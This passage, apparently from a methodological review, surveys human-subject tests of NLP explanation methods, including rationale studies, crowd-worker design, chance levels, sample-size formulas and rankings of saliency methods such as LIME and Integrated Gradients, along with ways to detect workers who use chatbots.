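Workers had a third option, "It's an Empty Input", which may explain the discrepancy. Shen and colleagues don't say how they coded it. If they coded it as 0, the published averages and standard deviations would imply that workers chose it for about 16% of the shortest rationales and 4% of the random texts. Other codes would give different percentages. But if workers did choose it more often for the shortest rationales, the significant result may largely reflect how often they thought the input was empty.

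The advantage for longer rationales is much better supported. If the answers are independent, the 9.5-point difference at 40% of the words is almost four times its standard error, and the differences at 30% and 50% are about three times theirs. Allowing for the limited number of reviews would weaken each result, but all three differences are in the same direction.

Most of this advantage comes from negative reviews. From a random half of the text, people recognised 84% of the positive reviews but only 63% of the negative ones. From the half LimitedInk selected, they again recognised 84% of the positive reviews, and 78% of the negative ones. The pattern was the same at 30%, and 40% was the only length at which the rationales also helped noticeably with positive reviews. Negative reviews probably benefit more because they contain a lot of neutral or friendly text about the plot and the actors,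 so a random sample can easily miss the complaint.

The scores for random text rise at every step, from 63% with a tenth of the words to 73.5% with half of them, although Shen and colleagues see no apparent trend. People benefit from having more to read even when the words are random, so LimitedInk can't be credited with all of the rationales' improvement from 61% to 81%.

Shen and colleagues measured A(reduced) and A(random), but no one in their study answered from the full reviews. Feng and colleagues measured A(original) and A(reduced). All three figures are needed to work out how much of the total loss came from shortness and how much from word choice, and neither study had all three.

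### Whole sentences against random sentences

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, compared larger pieces of text. Their neural network classified film reviews using attention, a mechanism that gives each sentence a weight in the decision. The three sentences with the largest weights served as the explanation. Mechanical Turk workers saw a review's predicted label and two copies of the full review, one with these sentences highlighted and the other with three random sentences. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or answered "equal".

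A majority of workers preferred the attention-based sentences for 57.23% of the 166 correctly classified reviews (about 95), the random sentences for 15.66% (about 26), and neither for 27.12% (about 45). The gap between attention-based and random sentences is far too large to be due to chance.

The random sentences were a reasonably strong control. The reviews averaged 32 sentences, and people had marked about eight sentences per training review as reasons for the label. Three random sentences from such a review have a 59% chance of including at least one marked sentence. But this test measured preference, as Feng and colleagues' did. Workers knew the label and could read the whole review, so their choices don't show whether anyone could infer the label from the three sentences alone.

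Strout and colleagues added the random comparison after a network trained on the sentences people had marked beat the attention-based network by 43.47% to 20.48%. They wanted to make sure that the attention-based network's explanations were at least better than a weak baseline. Without that check, a reader couldn't have told whether the preferred explanations were good or the others were worthless.

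The results look very different from Feng and colleagues' near-even splits, but the two studies tested different things. A highlighted sentence is readable even if it is irrelevant, while input reduction often leaves a word or two that no one could interpret. Strout and colleagues also didn't check whether their network would give the same answer from the three sentences alone. Their result therefore supports using attention to find sentences that people consider relevant, but doesn't show that people can understand what remains after a reduction.

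### Reading what the rationale leaves out

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a test of the words outside the rationale. Two evaluators read texts in which asterisks replaced every word of the rationale, and guessed the sentiment from the rest. If the rationale contained all the informative words, they should have been right only about half the time. After each guess, they said whether the remaining text had given them enough information.

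This test shows whether a rationale has missed evidence that people could use, which a random-deletion control can't reveal. It needs its own control, with the same number of randomly chosen words masked, because missing text alone may make people guess worse. It also works only for fairly long rationales. Masking two words of a long review will rarely stop people from recognising its sentiment, even if those words were important to the model.

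## Recruiting workers, showing the items and counting the answers

Each participant should see only one version of an item, because they would otherwise fill in the missing parts from memory. Researchers therefore need a plan for getting enough answers on every version.

### Assigning versions to workers

Shen and colleagues had a hard case, with five rationales and five random versions for each of their 100 reviews. Shen and colleagues assigned them in three steps:

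1. They split the reviews into 20 batches of five.
2. For each batch they made ten tasks. Every task contained all five reviews, each at a different length, and the ten tasks together covered every version of every review.
3. They recruited 200 workers through a paid qualification task, divided them at random into ten groups of 20, and gave each group one task from every batch.

Part of the scheme for one batch looks like this:

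| | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 | Review 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Rationale 10% | Rationale 20% | Rationale 30% | Rationale 40% | Rationale 50% |
| Group 2 | Rationale 20% | Rationale 30% | Rationale 40% | Rationale 50% | Rationale 10% |
| Group 6 | Random 10% | Random 20% | Random 30% | Random 40% | Random 50% |

A worker who completed all 20 tasks would read 100 different reviews, 20 at each length. But only 20 people can do any given task, and many of them may never take part. Shen and colleagues wanted seven workers per task and kept the tasks open for six days. Of the 200 workers, 110 took part and completed 1,169 of the 1,400 planned assignments, or about 5.8 per task.

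The scheme's weakness is that groups 1 to 5 saw only rationales and groups 6 to 10 saw only random words, so any comparison between the two also compares different people. Suppose the 110 workers were evenly split and their individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Chance differences between the two halves would then contribute a standard error of about 10 × √(2/55) = 1.9 points, raising the total standard error of the 2-point difference at the shortest length from 2.8 to about 3.4 points.

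With batches of ten reviews, each group could see all ten versions within a batch, so careful and careless workers would affect rationales and random words equally. A study with only an original, a reduced and a random version of each item needs just three groups. Group 1 sees the first item in its original form, the second reduced and the third cut at random. The other two groups see the same items with the versions rotated.

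Lu and colleagues had 40 versions of each text, because seven saliency methods and a random baseline each produced versions at five lengths. Each worker judged 100 items and saw no text twice. With 200 workers for each set of 100 texts, every version got five answers.

### Displaying the gaps

Lu and colleagues replaced each hidden word with one dot and left out punctuation. Workers could see where words had been hidden, and words from distant parts of a review did not appear side by side. Shen and colleagues used ellipses of random length so that workers could not tell how long the review was.

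How hidden words are shown to workers should depend on what the model received. A BERT classifier has information about word positions, and the dots give people similar information. LimitedInk multiplies the hidden words by zero instead of deleting them, so its classifier could in principle use positions that the ellipses concealed from workers.

If the model's input had gaps where words were removed, closing those gaps for the workers can change the meaning. If a method picks "not" and "good" from "The lead is not bad and the ending is good", a worker who reads "not good" will probably choose "negative". Dots between the words would at least show the worker that they weren't next to each other in the original.

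Layout can also affect how people read words when the full text is shown. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 Mechanical Turk workers 150 sentences from online reviews. Colour supposedly showed how much each word had mattered to a sentiment model, but the researchers had assigned the shades at random. Workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7.

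The shade had by far the largest effect on workers' ratings, as it should. But workers also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight characters, and lower ratings to words in longer sentences. Their ratings also rose during the session. The same three influences appeared when 25 German speakers rated sentences for a supposed fact-checking model. In another experiment, with 60 people and scores computed from a real model, only the influence of word length reappeared. It disappeared when bar charts replaced the coloured words.

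The colouring of neighbouring words can also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 workers to rate words in Wikipedia sentences. When the shades were random, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured word from outside the phrase could make its neighbour seem less important. The pattern changed when the shades came from a real model's scores, and within a phrase the neighbour on the right had the influence. Jacovi and colleagues claim only a "proof of existence" for such effects.

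Both studies give good reason to use one colour, a fixed-width font and the same kind of gap in every condition, and to shuffle the items separately for each worker. But the participants rated words in full sentences, so the results don't show how much layout changes accuracy on fragments.

### What an "I don't know" option does to chance

Workers who can't read a fragment may prefer to say so, but an "I don't know" option changes the chance level. Lu and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a vote, and treated an item as recognised only if the correct label got more of the five votes than any other option. With two labels, the correct one needs at least three votes, because if it gets only two, another option must get at least two of the remaining three.

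If workers know nothing, choose "I don't know" with probability d and otherwise guess evenly between the two labels, each vote is correct with probability p = (1 − d)/2. The chance of at least three correct votes is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Share of votes for "I don't know" | Items recognised by chance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 33% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |

A score far below 50% therefore doesn't mean that the words misled people. In this study, workers shown five random words from a film review scored 25%, which is what they would get if they chose "I don't know" 28% of the time and guessed the rest of the time. Ties also lower the chance level when there are more than two labels. Five people guessing among four news topics, with no "I don't know" option, would recognise 16% of the items, not 25%.

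The same problem can distort a comparison when researchers score each answer separately. Suppose there are two labels and workers understand 20% of the fragments in each of two conditions. In the first condition they guess on the rest and score 60%. In the second they choose "I don't know" for half of the rest, guess on the other half and score 40%. Giving half a point for each "I don't know" raises the second score to 60%, and with k labels the credit should be 1/k. The scale that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used has the same effect, since "no preference" scores zero, midway between a right and a wrong guess.

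Leaving out the "I don't know" answers is worse, because it keeps mainly the fragments that people found easy. Another solution is to make everyone choose a label and then ask how sure they are, which keeps the chance level at 50% and still shows which answers were guesses. Shen and colleagues used a confidence scale from 1, "I guess randomly", to 5, "very confident", but lost part of this advantage by also offering "It's an Empty Input" as an answer.

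### Pay, screening and exclusions

Shen and colleagues required workers to be in the United States, with at least 3,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. They paid $0.50 for the qualification task and $0.20 for each set of five reviews. To earn $15 an hour, a worker would have had to finish a set in 48 seconds. The five excerpts, from 10% to 50% of a review, add up to one and a half full reviews, so workers could earn more per hour by skimming. Lu and colleagues paid 330 yen for 100 items, which took 18 minutes on average. That comes to about 1,100 yen an hour, slightly above Japan's minimum wage.

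A minimum completion time catches only extreme cases. Lu and colleagues rejected anyone who finished the 100 items in less than two minutes (1.2 seconds per item) or answered "I don't know" to all of them. They also had members of their laboratory judge 100 of the 4,000 items in each dataset. Laboratory members and crowd workers agreed on whether an item was recognisable for 86% of the film reviews and 93% of the news texts. A check like this can reveal careless crowd work, although laboratory members may be better readers than the public.

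Attention checks work best when the answer is obvious to anyone who reads the item. Schuff and colleagues placed three trap sentences at random points in the last two thirds of the session, when workers were most likely to lose focus. They recruited a replacement for the one worker among the first 50 who failed all three.

Researchers should never exclude people for doing badly on the reduced inputs. If 1,000 workers guess between two labels for each of 20 unreadable fragments, about 21 of them will get at least 15 right by luck. If the researcher then keeps only workers who score 75% or more, the results will make the fragments look readable. The 75% cut-off that King and colleagues applied to their recognition task runs a similar risk. It is safer to screen workers with a few complete texts that have obvious answers, and to fix the exclusion rule before collecting any data.

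Exclusions can also change who is in the sample. Of the 165 people King and colleagues kept, only 1.8% were aged 18 to 30, the youngest group. Prolific has plenty of young adults, since half of the people in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' sample were 29 or younger. King and colleagues don't give the ages of the people they removed, so the imbalance may have come from recruitment, the exclusions or both.

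Bin Rawshan and colleagues screened people with comprehension questions before the main task, so the exclusions couldn't depend on its results. Even so, a model of random answering best fit the answers of 14.2% of those who remained.

### Workers who use language models

If a worker pastes a fragment into a chatbot and copies its answer, the study measures how well a language model reads, not how well a person does. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for language model use in a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected it in 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. All the participants had approval rates above 98%, so the usual filter on approval rate offered little protection. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, so they may not have been answering independently.

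These percentages are estimates, because nobody knows for certain who used a model. Participants counted as suspected users if they admitted using one, if they both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or if they pasted something for every open-ended question. The evidence comes mostly from written answers, whereas a test of reduced inputs usually requires only a click, so workers have less to gain from using a chatbot.

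Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 all answered correctly. Only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users answered it correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin think some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without paying attention.

Random clicking would shrink the differences measured in a test of reduced inputs. If 30% of workers click at random, a true difference of 10 points between conditions would be measured as 7. Chatbot use could instead raise the scores. If people are right on 47% of the fragments and a chatbot on 80%, the measured accuracy would be about 50% when 8% of the answers come from chatbots and about 75% when 84% do.

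Researchers disagree about how often crowd workers use AI to produce their answers. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that such submissions are rare but routinely approved. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. More experienced researchers noticed it more often, so some of the other 56 may have missed it.

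The common safeguards work unevenly:

- **Speed limits.** Of the 44 researchers, 28 treated unusually fast completion as a sign of language-model use. But Xu and Malkin's suspected users were, if anything, slower, with a median of 607 seconds against 372.
- **Asking people not to use AI.** No one among 50 Prolific participants came under suspicion after such a request, compared with four of 50 without it, but a difference this small could easily be chance. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that the request may even give people the idea.
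- **Blocking copy and paste.** On Mechanical Turk this seems to have reduced language-model use, but 29.4% of participants then gave poor answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour in the Centipede Game* (2026) combined a block with a comprehension test, and its authors acknowledge that a chatbot on a second device is much harder to detect.
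- **Simple open-ended questions.** Asked for the shape of a red ball, 80.4% of suspected users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while 68.6% of the others wrote "round" or "circle". One such answer proves nothing, but it can support other evidence.

Browser agents, programs that operate a web page on their own, need different defences. None of Xu and Malkin's participants used one, but when Xu and Malkin tested agents from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to continue. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends adding questions that people can't see but that a program reading the page's code may answer, though it notes that advanced agents can filter these out. Defending against agents is likely to get harder, as the title of *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*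 (2026) suggests.

For a test of reduced inputs, the best precautions are probably to choose the platform carefully, record pasting and switches between browser tabs, and ask workers for a short written reason on a few items. A small supervised group would give a useful comparison. If the online workers score much higher than this group on the reduced inputs, they may have used chatbots.

### Replacing the workers altogether

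*Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) examines whether researchers doing empirical work on language could openly use a language model as the reader instead of paying to recruit people. It cites tasks on which models are already more accurate than crowd workers.

The test is meant to find out what people can recognise, so greater accuracy doesn't make a model a better substitute for them. Feng and colleagues' second entailment model classified the reduced hypotheses much more accurately than people did, so using it in their place would have made the hypotheses seem far easier for people than they were. A current language model might perform more like people, or it might be even better at using fragments they can't understand. To find out, researchers would have to give the same fragments to the model and a group of people and compare their mistakes item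 by item.

Simulated readers can still help with planning. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built artificial participants from a model of human memory and attention, fitted to their real participants' answers, and used them to try out experiments that would be expensive to run. They treat the results as hypotheses and insist that any firm conclusion requires real user studies.

### Turning answers into a score

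Researchers can average accuracy over all the answers, or take a majority vote on each item and count how many items the majority got right. If each of five workers has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right 68% of the time. With an individual accuracy of 80%, the majority is right 94% of the time, and with 40%, it is right 32% of the time. The majority scores from Jain and colleagues and from Lu and colleagues therefore aren't comparable with the individual accuracies that Shen and colleagues report.

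Majority voting makes sense when there is a true label to recover and workers' mistakes are noise. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had that kind of task. Mechanical Turk workers said whether pictures contained things such as lizards, and were wrong about 13% of the time. To combine their answers, Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule, which for an error rate η comes to

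odds after voting = odds before voting × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes votes − no votes)

Suppose that 1% of pictures contain a lizard and η is 0.13. Two votes for "yes" and one for "no" raise the probability of a lizard to only 6%, although a majority vote would give "yes". Three votes for "yes" raise it to 75%. In tests, this method needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

A test of reduced inputs, however, is meant to measure people's mistakes, so a method that corrects them removes the result. One version of the Bayesian method also takes its starting odds from an image model, which would mix the model's judgement into a score meant to reflect only people's answers.

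An average keeps the mistakes, but it treats 20 answers from one worker as if they came from 20 people. A mixed-effects model avoids this by estimating how much workers and items differ:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · reduced + β₂ · original + u + v

Here p is the probability that a given worker is right on a given item. "Reduced" and "original" are each 1 for that version of the item and 0 otherwise, so both are 0 for a random version. The term u is higher for better workers, and v is higher for easier items. β₁, the number of most interest, measures the advantage of the reduced words over random ones. A β₁ of 0.2 corresponds to a rise in p from 50% to 55%.

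Schuff and colleagues' analysis of importance ratings included effects for both participants and sentences. Bin Rawshan and colleagues included effects only for participants, so their margins of error don't account for how the results might have differed with other table rows. No such model can make up for having very few participants, such as the four volunteers who judged CIFAR-10 pictures, because four people are too few to estimate well how much people in general differ.

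### How many items and answers to collect

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people do better than the 50% they would get by guessing, and expects them to score 55%. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of independent answers needed is

n = (1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 0.50 and p₁ = 0.55, this comes to about 783. If people are likely to score 60%, about 194 are enough.

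Because answers to the same fragment tend to agree, collecting several per item requires a larger total. If m workers judge each item and their answers have a correlation of ρ, the researcher has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five workers and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The study then needs about 1,723 answers, or 345 items. For an expected score of 60%, it needs 86 items.

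| Workers per item | Factor | Items needed to detect 55% | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 783 | 783 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 418 | 1,254 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 345 | 1,725 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 290 | 2,900 |

When new items cost nothing to produce, as with automatic reduction, it is cheaper to use many items with few workers on each. Paying several workers per item is worthwhile if the researcher also wants to know which fragments people can read.

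Many of the studies so far used 100 items. With five answers each and a correlation of 0.3, that is equivalent to 500 / 2.2 = 227 independent answers, enough to detect a score about 9 points above chance. Recruiting more workers to judge the same 100 items could raise this to at most 100 / 0.3 = 333 independent answers.

Comparing reduced with random versions takes more data than comparing either with a fixed chance level, since both scores are uncertain. Detecting a difference between 55% and 50% takes about 1,565 independent answers per condition. Using the same items and workers in both conditions usually lowers this number, because differences in difficulty and skill partly cancel out. Researchers can run a small pilot study to estimate how correlated the answers in the two conditions are and how many fewer they need. They should also recruit about one and a half times as many people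 as they need, since the studies by King and colleagues and by Bin Rawshan and colleagues each excluded nearly a third of their participants.

### What to report

To repeat a study of this kind, other researchers need to know:

- the model and its version, the reduction procedure and its stopping rule, and every fragment with the model's answer to it
- how the researcher made the random versions, and whether each worker saw a new one
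- the platform, dates, country, entry requirements, pay and median completion time
- which worker saw which version of each item, and how many answers each version received
- the exact instructions and a screenshot that shows how the gaps looked
- the answer options, the treatment of "I don't know" and ties, and whether "correct" means the gold label or the model's answer
- the exclusion rules, when the researcher fixed them, how many people each one removed, and the results with everyone included
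- the precautions against language models, the number of suspected users and what happened to their answers
- the planned sample size, with the difference and correlation behind it
- the method for combining answers, together with every individual answer under an anonymous worker number

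## Comparing explanation methods by what people can read from them

The same test can rank explanation methods. The researcher keeps the model and the texts fixed, takes each method's top-ranked words, and compares how often people recognise the label from them. The best method has differed between studies so far, with LIME last in one and first in another.

### Seven saliency methods on one classifier

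Lu and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on positive and negative film reviews and another on news items from four categories (world, sports, business and science). From each dataset they took 100 correctly classified texts, with equal numbers from each class. They ranked the words of each text with seven saliency methods and, as a baseline, at random. Five workers judged each selection of the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words. In total, 400 workers judged these texts, and another 400 judged texts that the model had misclassified.

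Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral input, moves to the real one in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. Vanilla Gradient uses only the gradient at the real input, and Input×Grad multiplies that gradient by the input. DeepLIFT compares the outputs for the real text and a reference text, then traces the difference back to individual words. The last two methods average the attention that BERT gives each word, one over all its layers and the other in the last layer only.

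Lu and colleagues combined the five lengths into one score per method:

s_j = Σ_k w_k · p_jk, with w_k = p̄ / (K · p̄_k)

Here p_jk is the share of texts that people recognised from the top k words of method j, p̄_k is its average over all methods, p̄ is its average over all methods and lengths, and K is the number of lengths, 5. Harder lengths get more weight, so for the film reviews the weight is 0.235 at five words and 0.180 at forty. The weights make little difference, since plain averages would rank the methods in the same order on the reviews and swap only one close pair on the news.

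| Method | Reviews, 5 words | Reviews, 40 words | Reviews, score | News, 5 words | News, 40 words | News, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 74 | 87 | 82.3 | 79 | 80 | 82.0 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 75 | 85 | 79.5 | 65 | 77 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 84 | 78.5 | 73 | 80 | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 53 | 78 | 66.9 | 56 | 81 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 67 | 53.5 | 61 | 77 | 68.1 |
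| Input×Grad | 46 | 52 | 52.1 | 61 | 74 | 71.5 |
| Random words | 25 | 54 | 42.9 | 46 | 73 | 64.1 |
| LIME | 30 | 44 | 39.0 | 33 | 75 | 62.9 |

Although there were two labels, five random words from a review scored only 25%, because ties and majorities for "I don't know" counted as failures. The baseline for the other methods is therefore the random-word score rather than 50%.

Lu and colleagues report that the top four methods on the reviews beat random words significantly on both datasets, while DeepLIFT, Input×Grad and LIME did not. It is less certain that Integrated Gradients ranks first. Its lead over Vanilla Gradient on the reviews is 2.8 points, which would be only about one standard error even if the results at the five lengths were independent. Its lead over the runner-up on the news is 5.1 points, or about two standard errors on the same assumption.

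On the news items, the methods differ mainly when few words are visible. At 40 words, the random ranking scored 73% and the others between 74% and 81%. The small gap is unsurprising because the items are short. The four complete items in the workers' instructions have between 21 and 42 words, so the top 40 words are often nearly the whole text. The labels are also debatable. In the instructions, the example of "Science" is a story about a software company listing its shares, which many readers would call business news. A score of about 80% may be close to the best people can do, but nobody in the study judged the full texts.

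The workers, recruited through the Japanese platform Lancers, also read the texts in a foreign language. The instructions asked for intermediate English and allowed them to translate unfamiliar words. Reading in a foreign language may have lowered all the scores, but it does not obviously explain why the methods ranked as they did.

### Why LIME may have done so badly

For one negative review, LIME's five top words were "sense", "woman", "for", "about" and "couple", while five of the seven methods picked "dull". Lu and colleagues suggest that LIME and the other weak methods did poorly because they score the numbers that represent a word inside the model rather than the word itself. But Integrated Gradients, which came first, also works on those numbers.

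The settings are another possible explanation. Lu and colleagues ran every method with the default settings of Captum, a software library. According to its documentation, Captum's *Lime* makes 25 altered copies of each text by default, randomly keeping or dropping each feature in each copy. If the features are words, LIME estimates a word's weight from about a dozen copies with the word and a dozen without it, while all the other words change too. A review in this study could have up to 256 tokens, and 25 observations can't determine that many weights. ELI5, another library, uses 5,000 copies by default, which would make the random error in each weight about √200, or 14, times smaller.

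In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study, which also used 5,000 copies, LIME was the best of nine methods at helping people guess the predicted class. They used a different classifier and different texts, so the number of copies may not be the whole reason. Rerunning LIME on Lu and colleagues' texts with 5,000 copies and new readers would settle the question.

LIME also did far better in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022), which used reviews from the same film site. Thirty students inferred the sentiment of 50 correctly classified reviews from ten words each. They were right 84.13% of the time with LIME, while people in Lu and colleagues' study recognised 28% of reviews from ten LIME words. The students' figure excludes "neutral / can't decide" answers, which made up 19.22% of the total for LIME. Counting those as wrong lowers LIME's accuracy to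 about 68%, still well above 28%.

Second place in the student study also depends on how neutral answers are counted. With neutral answers excluded, a method called L2X scored 83.03%, slightly below LIME, but only 12.22% of its answers were neutral. If neutral answers count as wrong, its score falls to about 73%, which is higher than LIME's. The study's own method, AIM, ranks first either way.

### When more words make people fail

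In Lu and colleagues' study, people sometimes classified a text correctly from a few words but not from a longer selection by the same method. The researchers call this a flip. In their example, Integrated Gradients ranked the words of a negative review. Workers recognised the review as negative from five words, which included "problem", and from ten, which included "ruins", but not from 20, 30 or 40. The researchers suspect that "well" and "movie" misled the workers.

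Flips were common. With Integrated Gradients, 28 of the 100 reviews and 15 of the 100 news items flipped. With LIME, 54 reviews and 23 news items flipped, and with random words, 42 and 19 did. Lu and colleagues contrast this with pictures, where someone who has recognised a cat will rarely fail to recognise it when more of the picture appears. In text, a single added word can change how a whole selection reads.

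Some flips must also be due to chance, because different workers judged each length. Suppose a text has an 80% chance of being recognised at each of the five lengths. It avoids a flip only if every failure comes before every success, which has a probability of 0.44 (the sum of 0.8ᵇ × 0.2⁵⁻ᵇ for b from 0 to 5). The text would flip 56% of the time even without any misleading words. The observed counts don't show how many flips were due to chance. Researchers could find out by giving the same selections to new workers and seeing which texts flip again.

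### Automated measures put LIME first

Researchers often rank methods without readers, using two measures that DeYoung and colleagues made standard. If r is the set of top-ranked words in a text x, and f(y | x) is the model's confidence in its prediction y, then

comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without r)

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r)

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 for the full text, 0.40 without the top words and 0.90 with only the top words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good results because the model relied on the top words and little else.

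Lu and colleagues compared their human scores with published automated ones. The figures for these two measures came from *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), for which Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues trained their own BERT classifier. The last column below shows a third measure from the same paper. A "student" model learns to imitate the classifier with the help of explanations, then predicts the classifier's answers on new texts without them, so an explanation can't simply reveal the answer.

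| Method | People's score | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 82.3 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 93.1 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 79.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 92.0 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 94.55 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 92.7 |
| Input×Grad | 52.1 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 91.95 |
| Random words | 42.9 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 91.5 |
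| LIME | 39.0 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 91.95 |

LIME ranks last when tested with people but first on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It has an advantage on these two measures because it learns its weights from texts with missing words, and the measures test the model on such texts. On the student measure, LIME barely beats random words.

Most of the disagreement between comprehensiveness and the human results comes from LIME. The other six rows form 15 pairs, and comprehensiveness orders 12 of them as the human results do, reverses two and ties one. Sufficiency reverses five. But the LIME words that people read came from a different classifier than the LIME words used for the automated scores, and possibly from different settings. The table is therefore weak evidence that people and automated measures disagree about the same explanations. A proper comparison would compute all the measures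 on the words the workers saw.

Lu and colleagues also list three measures that agree completely with their human ranking. One covered three of the methods, and the other two covered only two each. Two rankings of two methods will match by chance half the time.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also have problems. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) used an added procedure to raise both scores without changing the model's accuracy on its task. On a dataset of medical evidence, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 stayed at 58.2.

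More recent work adds random baselines to the automated measures. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, count how often an explanation's words preserve the model's answer better than random sets of the same size. They tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. When they deleted all the other words, the explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. The result also depended on how they removed words. For Llama-3.2 on textual entailment, attention-based explanations beat 86.4% of the random sets when the other words were deleted, but only 42.6% when words from other texts replaced them.

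Basu and Chakraborty then checked whether explanations that did well on their test also overlapped more with the words people had marked. For three models on e-SNLI, they found no detectable correlation (|r| < 0.04), though about 400 examples per model are too few to rule out a small one. Nobody read the selected words, so the result is only about overlap. The rules for marking words in e-SNLI also differed by label.

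### Texts that the model got wrong

Lu and colleagues repeated their test with 100 misclassified texts from each dataset, again counting a text as recognised if people chose its true label. Scores fell sharply on the reviews. With five words, the number of recognised texts dropped from 66 to 15 for attention over all layers, from 75 to 33 for Vanilla Gradient, and from 25 to 19 for random words.

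The scores don't establish Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the model had failed to highlight the right words and that the saliency methods correctly reveal this. As explained earlier, a good explanation of a wrong prediction should lead people to the wrong label, but this study counted both wrong labels and "I don't know" as failures. People failed to recognise 85 reviews from attention's top five words. Those selections could therefore all be clear accounts of the model's mistakes, all be unreadable, or be a mixture of the two. Lu and colleagues published the individual answers, so anyone can count how often people chose the model's label.

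People recognised the true category of 50 news items from the top five words of Integrated Gradients, compared with 15 from random words. The Integrated Gradients words led many readers to the right answer on items that the model had got wrong. This may be because the method, like four of the others, requires the researcher to choose which label to explain. Lu and colleagues don't say which label they used, but if it was the true one, the method would have selected evidence against the model's own answer.

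With 40 words shown, every method, including the random baseline, scored between 21 and 26 on these items. Readers could see most of each text, yet they agreed with the dataset's label on only about a quarter of the items. Many of the labels may be doubtful, or people may make the same mistakes as BERT. In either case, the low scores reflect the texts more than the explanations.

### One classifier, several winners

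Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared nine methods on each of three tasks, using 100 texts per dataset. This gave 900 questions for each task and dataset. For the product reviews, 367 people answered on Mechanical Turk. Judging scientific abstracts takes some background knowledge, so 121 graduates and postgraduate students answered those questions.

Two of the methods were new. Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to find the phrases that raised the predicted class's score most. The other trains decision trees to imitate the last part of the network. These trees classify by a series of yes-or-no tests, and the method reports the phrases that passed them.

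The table shows average scores on the scale from −1 to 1 for two of the tasks. In the first, people guessed the class from the evidence alone. In the second, they saw an uncertain prediction with evidence for and against it, and guessed the true class.

| Method | Class from evidence, reviews | Class from evidence, abstracts | Uncertain prediction, reviews | Uncertain prediction, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
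| LIME | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| LRP, words | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Random phrases | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Random words | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

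LIME was clearly best when people had to guess the class from the evidence, but no better than random words when they had to check an uncertain prediction. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME found convincing words for both sides, which left people undecided.

LRP did better on uncertain predictions partly because its evidence was less closely tied to the class it was supposed to support. In one case the model leaned towards physics for a computer-science abstract. LRP's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients", a machine-learning phrase that did not support that prediction, and a participant who saw it chose computer science with confidence. A researcher therefore can't use a ranking from one task to choose a method for the other.

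No method did well on the remaining task, picking the better of two classifiers. The highest average was 0.07 on the reviews and 0.12 on the abstracts.

### Uncovering pictures step by step

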